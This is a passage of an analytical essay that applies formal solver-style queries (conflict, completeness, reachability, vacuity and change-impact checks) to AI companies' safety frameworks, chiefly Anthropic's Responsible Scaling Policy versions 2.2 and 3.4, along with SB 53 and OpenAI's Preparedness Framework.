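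Other conflicts remain however carefully the author words the rules. Suppose a company promises to delete the weights of any dangerous model it can't protect from theft. It also promises to keep the weights of every model it has released, so that researchers can investigate past incidents. Both promises have a good purpose, and the company can usually honor both. But if it finds that it can't protect a dangerous model it has released, it has to break one of the promises. Defining "delete" or "keep" more clearly won't help, so the company needs a priority rule, for example that preventing theft comes first.

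Lawyers have several general priority rules. For example, a statute overrides a contract, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. SB 53 also states some of its own. It gives way to federal law that preempts it, and to a contract with a federal agency where the two strictly conflict. It overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Its duties add to those under other laws.

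Anthropic's RSP allows it to redact a Risk Report because of "contractual obligations with third parties". SB 53 permits redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws, but its list doesn't include contracts. Suppose a developer has released a model, and a contract forbids it to publish a summary of the test results that SB 53 requires. Under these rules, the developer has to publish the summary if the other party is a private company and none of the permitted reasons applies. If the other party is a federal agency, the SB 53 requirement doesn't apply.

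A framework could also let a person decide. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities according to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer "or CEO", which left open what would happen if they disagreed. Version 3.4 gives judgement calls on interpretation to the officer alone. This is enough to produce a decision, but neither a solver nor an outside reader can work it out in advance. For a conflict the company can foresee, such as one between deleting and keeping a model's weights, it would be better for the policy to state which obligation takes priority.

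## Searching for gaps and for conditions that can never apply

A conflict arises when a company has more duties than it can fulfil. A policy can also impose too few duties, either because no rule covers a situation or because the rule that seems to cover it can never take effect. These faults are easy to miss because nobody breaks a rule when they occur. A solver can search for them with three queries.

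### Completeness, reachability and vacuity

A completeness query looks for a state in which the company has no duty. If a policy has *n* commitments, each with its own trigger, the query is:

- relevant and not trigger₁ and not trigger₂ and … and not triggerₙ

If the solver returns "satisfiable", its example is a possible gap. The analyst has to write "Relevant", a description of the situations the policy is meant to address, and choose which duties count. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports whatever happens, so a query about duties of any kind would always return "unsatisfiable". A query about one kind of duty, such as a duty to delay a model, is more useful.

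A reachability query asks whether a trigger can ever be true:

- possible and trigger

Here "possible" stands for facts about the world, such as the range of test scores (0 to 100). It should not include the company's duties, because some triggers apply only when the company has breached one. If an encoding of version 2.2 of the RSP assumed that Anthropic always had the required safeguards, the solver would wrongly report that the trigger for interim measures could never apply.

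A vacuity query checks whether a guarantee holds only because its trigger never fires. For a guarantee of the form "if trigger, then result", the analyst runs two queries:

- policy and trigger and not result
- policy and trigger

If the solver finds no state where the trigger occurs without the result, the guarantee holds. If it also finds no state where the trigger occurs at all, the guarantee holds vacuously, because it can never apply. Suppose the toy company that never deploys a model scoring above 80 also guarantees that outside experts have reviewed every deployed model with such a score. The solver confirms this guarantee only because the company never deploys such a model.

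A company's compliance record can also be vacuous. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its current models did not yet require external review, although it was already running pilots. It could then have truthfully said that it had completed every external review the new policy required, but this would have been no evidence that it would complete one when a model did require it.

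### Appendix A in seven states

Appendix A of version 3.4 is a good place to try these queries because it contains the policy's commitments to delay AI development and deployment. Each depends on what Anthropic's competitors are doing. The labels "lead" and "matching" and the encoding below were created for this analysis.

| Commitment | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
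| Matching | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop, such a model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

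The encoding assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. It is unclear whether this is true now, because Anthropic's declaration of 10 November rests on expectations about future models. The lead commitment covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so an expectation could be enough, but Zinner notes that the filing gives no dates. The forecasting site FutureSearch is asking whether Anthropic will formally state before 21 May 2027 that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds. It does not count the November filing alone as a "yes".

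Three yes-or-no variables describe the competitors:

- has: at least one competitor already has a highly capable model
- soon: at least one competitor will soon develop one
- contained: every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained

Three such variables normally give eight states, but one is impossible, which leaves seven. If no competitor has such a model or soon will, then no competitor can fail the test in "contained", so "contained" is true.

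Suppose for now that Anthropic has full evidence about its competitors. The lead commitment then applies when "soon" is false, and the matching commitment applies when "contained" is true. The table also shows a narrower reading of the lead commitment, whose title, "Anthropic in the lead", suggests that it applies only if no competitor already has such a model.

| State | A rival has one | A rival soon will | All such rivals contain the risk | Lead, literal reading | Lead, title reading | Matching |
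|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes, as there are none | Applies | Applies | Applies vacuously |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | – | – | Applies |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Applies | – | Applies |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Applies | – | – |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Applies |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | – |

Both commitments are reachable, since each applies in at least one state. The upleveling commitment is missing from the table because it could apply in any of the seven states and never requires a delay.

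The matching commitment applies in state 1, but Anthropic satisfies it automatically because it has no competitors at the frontier. Only the lead commitment requires it to act. The vacuous requirement is harmless in the current policy but could mislead someone editing it. If Anthropic deleted the lead commitment, a completeness query would still report that state 1 was covered, although Anthropic would have nothing to do. Adding "and there is at least one such competitor" to the trigger for matching would prevent this.

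The completeness query for duties to delay is:

- soon and not contained

The solver finds states 3 and 7. In both, a competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, and at least one competitor that has or will soon have such a model can't show that the risk is contained. Under the title reading, the query becomes "(has or soon) and not contained", and the solver also finds state 5.

In state 5, a competitor already has a highly capable model but can't show that it is safe, and no competitor will soon develop another. Read literally, the text would require Anthropic to delay as though it were in the lead, because a competitor that *has developed* a model is not one that *will soon develop* it. The omission of competitors that already have a model looks accidental, since the trigger for matching includes both groups ("have developed, or will soon develop"). Anthropic probably means the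 title reading.

The difference may rarely matter, because a company that has built one highly capable model will usually be working on the next, so "soon" will be true. States 4 and 5 therefore mostly describe a competitor that has stopped development. But if it stopped for safety reasons, which it could have, the wording would determine whether Anthropic had to stop too.

The word "all" also narrows the matching commitment. If four of five competitors with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained but the fifth can't, the commitment doesn't apply. Anthropic then has no duty under it to match the four, although the upleveling commitment may still require Anthropic to try to adopt particular measures.

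### When the evidence is missing

Anthropic will seldom have full evidence. To represent this, the encoding needs separate variables for what is true and what Anthropic can show:

- leadEvidence → not soon
- matchEvidence → contained

Under these lines, strong or clear evidence is never misleading, but a fact can be true without Anthropic having evidence of it. The lead commitment now applies only if leadEvidence is true, and the matching commitment only if matchEvidence is true. The solver can make both variables false in any of the seven states, so every state now has a version with no duty to delay. Five states that had that duty on the literal reading can lose it, as can four on the title reading.

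Two of these cases are worrying. In state 1, no competitor is close, so Anthropic could delay without anyone overtaking it, but the lead commitment doesn't apply if Anthropic can't establish that no competitor is close. In state 6, all the leading developers can show that their models are safe, but if they haven't shown Anthropic, it has no duty to match them. If every developer adopted the same appendix, they could all be careful and willing to delay, yet none would be required to delay, because each lacked evidence about the others.

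Clear evidence about a competitor is probably hard to get. METR had weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic probably has to judge its competitors on much less evidence.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in the appendix. It expects to often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and to have to use its "best judgment".

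Anthropic could instead have reversed the burden of proof, as version 2.2 did for capability thresholds, so that it had to delay unless it had evidence that a competitor was close. This would cover state 1, but Anthropic would have to delay whenever it knew too little about its competitors, even if one of them was about to overtake it. A milder fix would require Anthropic to state in each Risk Report what evidence it has on each trigger. That wouldn't add a duty to delay, but readers would know which row of the table Anthropic thought applied.

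### How the lead commitment starts and ends

The lead commitment starts only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will *soon* develop such a model, and it ends once Anthropic stops believing that it has a *significant* lead. These two conditions are not opposites, and neither "soon" nor "significant" has a number attached.

Suppose the nearest competitor will have such a model in *t* months, "soon" means within 6 months, and a significant lead is at least 12:

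- start: *t* > 6
- end: *t* < 12

The solver might return *t* = 9 as a state that satisfies both. Anthropic's duty to delay would then end as soon as it began. The literal reading of state 5 has the same result without invented numbers, since a company whose competitor already has the model presumably doesn't believe it has a significant lead.

If the numbers are the other way round, so that the duty starts above 12 months and ends below 6, no state satisfies both conditions. But between 6 and 12 months, Anthropic's duty depends on its history. With a lead of 9 months, it must still delay if the lead has shrunk from 14 months, but not if the lead was never more than 9. This arrangement makes some sense because it keeps the duty from switching on and off with every new estimate. The different standards of proof may have a similar effect, because Anthropic can believe it has a lead without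 having clear evidence of one.

The end condition also limits how long the delay can last. In the example with a 14-month lead, if Anthropic stops and its competitors continue at the same pace, after 8 months the lead is down to 6 months. Soon afterwards the duty to delay ends, whether or not Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The commitment is therefore a promise to use part of a lead for safety, which is weaker than a promise to wait until the model is safe. The matching commitment can apply instead if the competitor that has caught up is careful, but if that competitor is careless, Anthropic is in state 3.

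An analyst can confirm this by asking the solver for a state in which Anthropic has kept the lead commitment throughout, has no strong argument, and is free to deploy. The solver returns "satisfiable", which means such a state is possible. Someone who read only the sentence "We will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" might expect it to be impossible.

### Why Anthropic leaves careless competitors out

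States 3 and 7 are intentional. Anthropic's introduction to version 3.4 describes a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on every developer, and no single one can keep it low. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

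According to GovAI, the old RSP began with strong mitigations and allowed Anthropic to lower them if its competitors did not have similar ones, while the new policy begins with weaker mitigations and adds stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real and thinks it better to admit the constraint than to retain a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. But it expects that dropping the commitment to pause will make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. It also argues that a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted others to act.

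Anthropic's reason fits states 3 and 7 well, because both involve a competitor that would continue without adequate protections. It fits the cases of missing evidence less well. If all the competitors are in fact careful, nobody with weak protections is setting the pace, and Anthropic has no duty only because it doesn't know this. Anthropic suggests a possible remedy in the appendix, where it says its commitments will work better if developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety.

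Anthropic still has other duties when a competitor is careless. If it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk, it may justify continuing partly with a marginal risk analysis, to show that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other systems pose anyway. In that case, its Risk Report must compare its models and mitigations with those of competitors, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

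A completeness query for explanations would therefore often find a duty in states 3 and 7, but the query for delays finds none. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction as a pause. A law requiring every leading developer to contain the risk would address states 3 and 7 more directly. GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead the company to push harder for such a law.

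Anthropic can also delay when it doesn't have to. Since version 3.1, the appendix has made clear that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. An encoder shouldn't turn this into a duty to pause, because Anthropic could consider pausing and decide not to.

Anthropic's recent delay of a frontier model seems to have been voluntary. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. That condition concerns Anthropic's own progress, whereas a delay under the lead commitment would last only as long as Anthropic believed it was well ahead. The delay alone doesn't show whether the commitment required it, because a company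 can take the same precaution without being obliged to.

### Triggers that are possible but may never fire

If a solver finds that a trigger is unreachable, the wording is at fault, and no change in the world will make the trigger fire. The triggers in Appendix A are all reachable. But a reachable trigger can still fail in practice, because nobody can measure whether its condition holds or because the only party who can declare the condition met does not want to.

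Biological risk illustrates the measurement problem. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

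Suppose a commitment began "if a trial shows that our newest model significantly helps people make biological weapons". A solver would easily find a state that satisfies this condition. In practice, a newer model would probably exist before the trial ended, so the condition might never be met. The old RSP avoided this problem by reversing the burden of proof. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that the threshold had been crossed.

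The threshold for automated research has also been hard to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model scored too close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. An encoding would record the survey result as a yes-or-no value, indistinguishable from the result of a precise test. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

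The other practical problem comes from the words "if we determine" in the automated-research threshold and "if we conclude" in the definition of a highly capable model. A reachability query treats Anthropic's conclusion as an ordinary variable and reports no fault. To expose the problem, the encoder classifies the conclusion as one of the company's choices and asks a stronger question:

- for some possible facts, every set of choices makes the trigger true

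There are no such facts. Even if AI had replaced the whole research staff, Anthropic could simply not draw the conclusion, and the trigger would not fire. The wording allows this, though that doesn't mean Anthropic would do it. The protection therefore depends on the company's honesty and on outside pressure.

According to GovAI, one reason for rewriting the RSP was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached the higher thresholds, since this could have required very costly mitigations or even a pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, predicts that a leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects a developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't.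 If both predictions are right, the exact wording matters less than a formal analysis assumes. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count.

In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met although outsiders could not have forced it to, which is some evidence against the pessimistic view. The declaration may have been easier to make because the new policy attaches milder consequences to the threshold, as the argument about incentives would predict. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. Zinner found the declaration only in the securities filing, not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

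One repair would be to let someone other than Anthropic trigger the rule, for example by adding "or if an external reviewer determines". The stronger query would then return "satisfiable", because Anthropic can't choose what the reviewer decides. Whether the rule was triggered would depend on the reviewer and the standard of proof. A rule that relied on Cotra's judgement probably would have been triggered, but one that relied on METR's November review might not have been, since METR called it only *plausible* that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

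### A test on Anthropic's first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its RSP and found four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. They make a useful retrospective test because they came from a real attempt to follow a framework and nobody chose them to suit a solver.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's response | Would an encoding have exposed it? |
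|---|---|---|
| It replaced placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, which may have required an update | Resolved the ambiguity | Yes, if the encoder noticed both readings |
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months | The unclear definition, yes; the delay, only with the actual dates |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish a "6x scaling buffer" | Replaced the buffer with more general requirements | Its purpose, yes; that nobody could reliably establish it, no |
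| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such omissions | No |

The placeholder tasks are the clearest success for an encoding. The policy named certain tasks for testing how well a model could act autonomously, and also described the standard that they represented, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Anthropic substituted tasks that it thought met the standard better. It then realised that one could read the policy as requiring an update whenever the tasks changed. An encoder would have had to decide whether the named tasks were part of the rule or only examples of it:

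- Reading 1: tested → meetsStandard
- Reading 2: tested → (meetsStandard and (tasksChanged → policyUpdated))

A query for a state where the two readings differ returns one that actually occurred, in which Anthropic has tested the model with new tasks that meet the standard but has not updated the policy. But the query only works if the person encoding the policy writes down both readings, and someone who saw the list as illustrative might have written only one.

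In the case of the late evaluation, the ambiguous definition of the interval was a fault in the text, while the delay was a matter of conduct. Anthropic did not explain the ambiguity, but it may have been whether the interval ends when the next round of tests starts or when it finishes. Suppose that three months is 92 days, and that the next round starts 80 days after the last one finished and takes 15 days. It finishes on day 95, which is three days late if the interval ends at the finish, but the round is well within the limit if the interval ends at the start. An encoder would have noticed the ambiguity when writing the rule for calculating the deadline.

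A solver couldn't have predicted that the staff would miss the deadline unless someone had entered how long good tests take. It could then have shown that the schedule had little slack, as in the Risk Reports example. A simple calendar would have been enough to show that the deadline was approaching. The RSP now requires a third party to check compliance with its main procedures about once a year, and an encoded list of deadlines would suit that job.

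Anthropic's repair introduced an ambiguity. Version 2.0 required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". The second condition could mean six calendar months or six months' worth of improvements. If a team improved a model for two months and then left it alone for four, an assessment would be due only under the calendar reading.

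The buffer was a safety margin between a model and a threshold. Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. A solver would not have found this problem, because the encoding would contain a variable such as "bufferEstablished", and nothing in the text prevents that variable from being true. The person writing the encoding might have asked what evidence would make it true, but only people who knew the state of the science could have answered.

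The encoding would, however, have shown what the buffer was for. Let *s* be a model's effective compute when Anthropic tests it, and let *T* be the level at which a model would cross the threshold. If capability depends only on effective compute and the next assessment comes after a fourfold increase at the latest, then:

- With the buffer: *T* > 6*s*. Every model up to the next assessment has at most 4*s*, so none can cross the threshold untested.
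- Without it: *T* > *s*. The solver can return *T* = 2*s*, and a model with 3*s* crosses the threshold before the next assessment.

So a sixfold buffer makes a fourfold interval safe, with some room for error. In version 2.0, Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, along with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect it. This more accurately reflected what the tests could show, but it made the guarantee depend on someone's judgement of "sufficiently". An encoding could at least have made explicit that, whatever the method, the distance had to exceed the growth allowed before the next assessment.

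The encoding would not have detected the weak tests. Some of them lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, or best-of-N sampling, which gives it several attempts and keeps the best. A solver takes the score as given. In the toy policy, a deployed model that could score 65 needs safeguards. If careless testing gives it a 55, it falls into the gap between 40 and 60, and the solver correctly reports that the company has no duty. The encoding could also require every test to use a list of standard techniques. That would reveal when a listed technique was left out, provided the testers reported truthfully which ones they had used.

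## Comparing versions and companies by what they permit

The queries so far check a single policy for faults. Change-impact analysis, which Margrave performs on access-control policies, could compare successive versions of one company's framework. It could also compare different companies' frameworks, though this is harder because companies use different terms.

### What a redline misses

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every word added or deleted since the previous version. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of RSP versions included redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A redline of version 3.0 would be of little use because it would mark almost every line.

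A short redline can also mislead. Version 2.2 amended one footnote, and Anthropic called the revision minor. The footnote dealt with which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It counts an insider as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. If the same definition fits version 2.1, the comparison looks like this:

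| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee without access to those systems, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| An employee with standing access, acting alone | In scope | Out of scope |
| A state-compromised employee who is not highly sophisticated | In scope | Out of scope |
| A state-compromised employee who is highly sophisticated | Out of scope | Out of scope |

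Change-impact analysis would return the two middle rows. Anthropic's reason for the change was that terrorists are more likely to get at a model's dangerous knowledge through a jailbreak than by stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about risk, so a reader rather than the solver would have to decide whether the two rows are minor.

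Some changes affect clauses that the redline doesn't mark. The RSP defines a "highly capable" model using the automated-research threshold, so each rewording of the threshold also changed when Anthropic must get an external review and when it must delay a model. The redline marks only the threshold, so a reader has to remember which other clauses depend on it. A formal encoding applies the change to those clauses automatically.

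Wording can also change without changing what a policy permits. The risk category called "high-stakes sabotage" in version 3.0 is called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4. A redline would mark the new name, but change-impact analysis would return nothing unless the conditions or duties under that heading also changed.

### A careless rival under versions 2.2 and 3.4

The rewrite matters most when an Anthropic model crosses a threshold, its safeguards aren't ready, and a rival goes ahead without such safeguards. The comparison below comes from reading the two texts, without using a solver.

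The thresholds in versions 2.2 and 3.4 don't match exactly, so the example assumes an acceleration of AI progress large enough to meet both. In version 2.2, the highest research threshold was the ability to fit two years of AI progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic put that rate at a 35-fold gain a year, so the threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold gain in a year. The example also assumes that Anthropic concludes the model is highly capable, that the missing safeguard is security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, and that the rival's behaviour poses a serious risk to the world.

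Version 2.2 describes the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable, so Anthropic would have had to hold back. The detailed fallback duties, such as interim measures, covered only the ASL-3 safeguards, so at this higher level the encoder can formalize only the general commitment.

The exception for careless rivals was in a footnote to the sentence on how Anthropic changes its policy, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have counted as a policy change, which the Board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no commitment to delay that covers this state.

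| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Must Anthropic hold the model back? | Yes, unless it lowers its required safeguards | No |
| Who must approve going ahead? | The Board, in consultation with the Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and the Trust if the decision rests largely on marginal risk |
| What must Anthropic admit? | The overall risk from AI, including its own systems | Any significant absolute risk from its own models |
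| What must it do about regulation? | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to act | Describe what it did to encourage regulation, if it relies on marginal risk |

The difference in the top row depends on the query. If the encoder treats lowering the safeguards as one of Anthropic's choices, Anthropic could eventually release the model without breaking its policy under both versions. If the encoder assumes Anthropic leaves its policy unchanged, version 2.2 forbids the release and version 3.4 allows it. So the rewrite changed the default more than it changed what was possible. GovAI reaches a similar conclusion in prose, noting that the footnote made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

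The other rows show a mix of stricter and weaker commitments. Anthropic went from consulting the Trust to needing its approval, at least when marginal risk is important to the decision. But a duty to lobby became a duty to report on lobbying, which Anthropic could fulfil by reporting that it had done very little.

According to GovAI, the original RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was so reckless that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The broader exception arrived with version 2.0 in October 2024, sixteen months before the rewrite that drew the criticism. If a rival was dangerous but not about to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic could not have loosened its restrictions under version 1.0, but could potentially have done so under version 2.0. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes many changes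 but doesn't mention this one.

A full comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.4 would return many other states. Three of them show how mixed the results would be:

- *A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher but doesn't greatly speed up AI progress.* Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Version 3.4 has no threshold at this level.
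- *A model significantly helps a novice build a radiological weapon.* Version 2.2 required ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons. GovAI found no explanation for the change in version 3.0, but suggests that Anthropic may now think radiological and nuclear risks unlikely to be catastrophic.
- *Anthropic uses a model internally that poses much greater misalignment risks than any it has analysed in public.* Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to share its evaluations of an unreleased model with the US government. Under version 3.4, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses such risks.

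### Reasons for the rewrite and reactions to it

Besides the collective action problem, Anthropic gave three reasons in February 2026 for restructuring the policy: its ambiguous test results weakened its public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible to achieve. As an example of the last, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

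Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the old structure but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also credited the old RSP with some successes: the ASL-3 standard had led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

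GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, is the most detailed outside assessment considered here. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied the new text. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They particularly value the Risk Reports because these cover models Anthropic uses internally and explain why it went ahead.

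Williams and Freund also have several objections. Many readers had taken the old commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so some now trust its promises less. Other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They think Anthropic could easily have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or Board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

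They consider three courses that Anthropic could have taken: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest, because Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic justify going ahead by claiming that its marginal contribution is small. The temptation remains, although the new policy makes the claim harder to make by requiring explanations and approvals.

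The main argument for the rewrite is therefore that it is more candid. The comparison of versions partly supports this, because the old guarantee was weaker than it looked. But defaults matter in a company under commercial pressure. Under version 2.2, the model stayed unreleased unless somebody proposed lowering the safeguards and got the change approved, whereas under version 3.4 somebody has to argue for the delay.

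Anthropic's leaders have since argued for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. Until Anthropic writes them into the RSP, a comparison of RSP versions won't show them. When it does, the careless-rival state would be worth rechecking, because a slowdown that ends when a rival speeds up would leave Anthropic's duty in that state unchanged.

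### Two studies that compare frameworks without logic

Two studies have asked, without using a solver, what the frameworks commit companies to.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. It does this separately for OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Board's Safety and Security Committee. The method comes from research on how objects make some actions easy and others hard. For example, a speed bump discourages speeding, and a locked gate refuses entry.

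They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks from the literature into 24 categories. OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation in 3 categories and some research in another 3. In the other 18 it only allows evaluation, and they found no category in which it demands any.

One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy could require anything, so the finding would not distinguish a strict framework from a loose one. Their better reason is that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the advisory group, can approve or reject its recommendations, and can decide without it.

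A solver could reach the same result by searching an encoding of those clauses for a state in which the group recommends a safeguard, leadership rejects it, and OpenAI deploys the model anyway. It would return "satisfiable" unless another clause ruled this out. But the encoding would not include the fact that the chief executive also co-led the Board committee that oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues found that outside the framework, by looking at who held which post.

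Their conclusion is about what the text guarantees, and OpenAI may do more than that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and treated stronger safeguards as a requirement.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) covered more companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each score. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%.

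The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by copying clauses its competitors have already published. The researchers acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field and that scoring involves subjective judgement, so the low scores are less damning than they look.

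This method is good at finding what is missing. For instance, most of the companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A completeness query would not reveal this, because a risk that nobody has named has no variable in the encoding. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, a gap that a solver would detect only if someone had encoded the expectation of audits.

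However, separate scores for each criterion can't show how clauses interact. The study assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, so a promise to pause could earn credit even if its trigger could never be met. The peer ceiling also assumes that one company could keep all the best clauses at once, but clauses from different frameworks could conflict, like the earlier promises to delete unprotected weights and to keep the weights of released models. A solver could check the hypothetical 54% framework for such conflicts before anyone recommended it.

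Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish weakening from sensible adaptation when there is no changelog. Change-impact analysis would give outsiders a list of the cases where commitments became weaker, but they would still need the company's reasons to judge whether each change was sensible.

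### The rival clause at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's safety commitments are also changing. The comparison here uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements but called the Preparedness Framework its foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming, but the Astra announcement two weeks later still linked to the April 2025 update. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on another framework, to codify structured arguments that a training run is safe.

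According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its own requirements if other developers release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. This clause is close to Anthropic's old footnote, but the triggers differ.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No separate clause |
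| What the company may then do | Lower its required safeguards | Adjust its safety requirements | Go ahead, since no commitment requires a delay |

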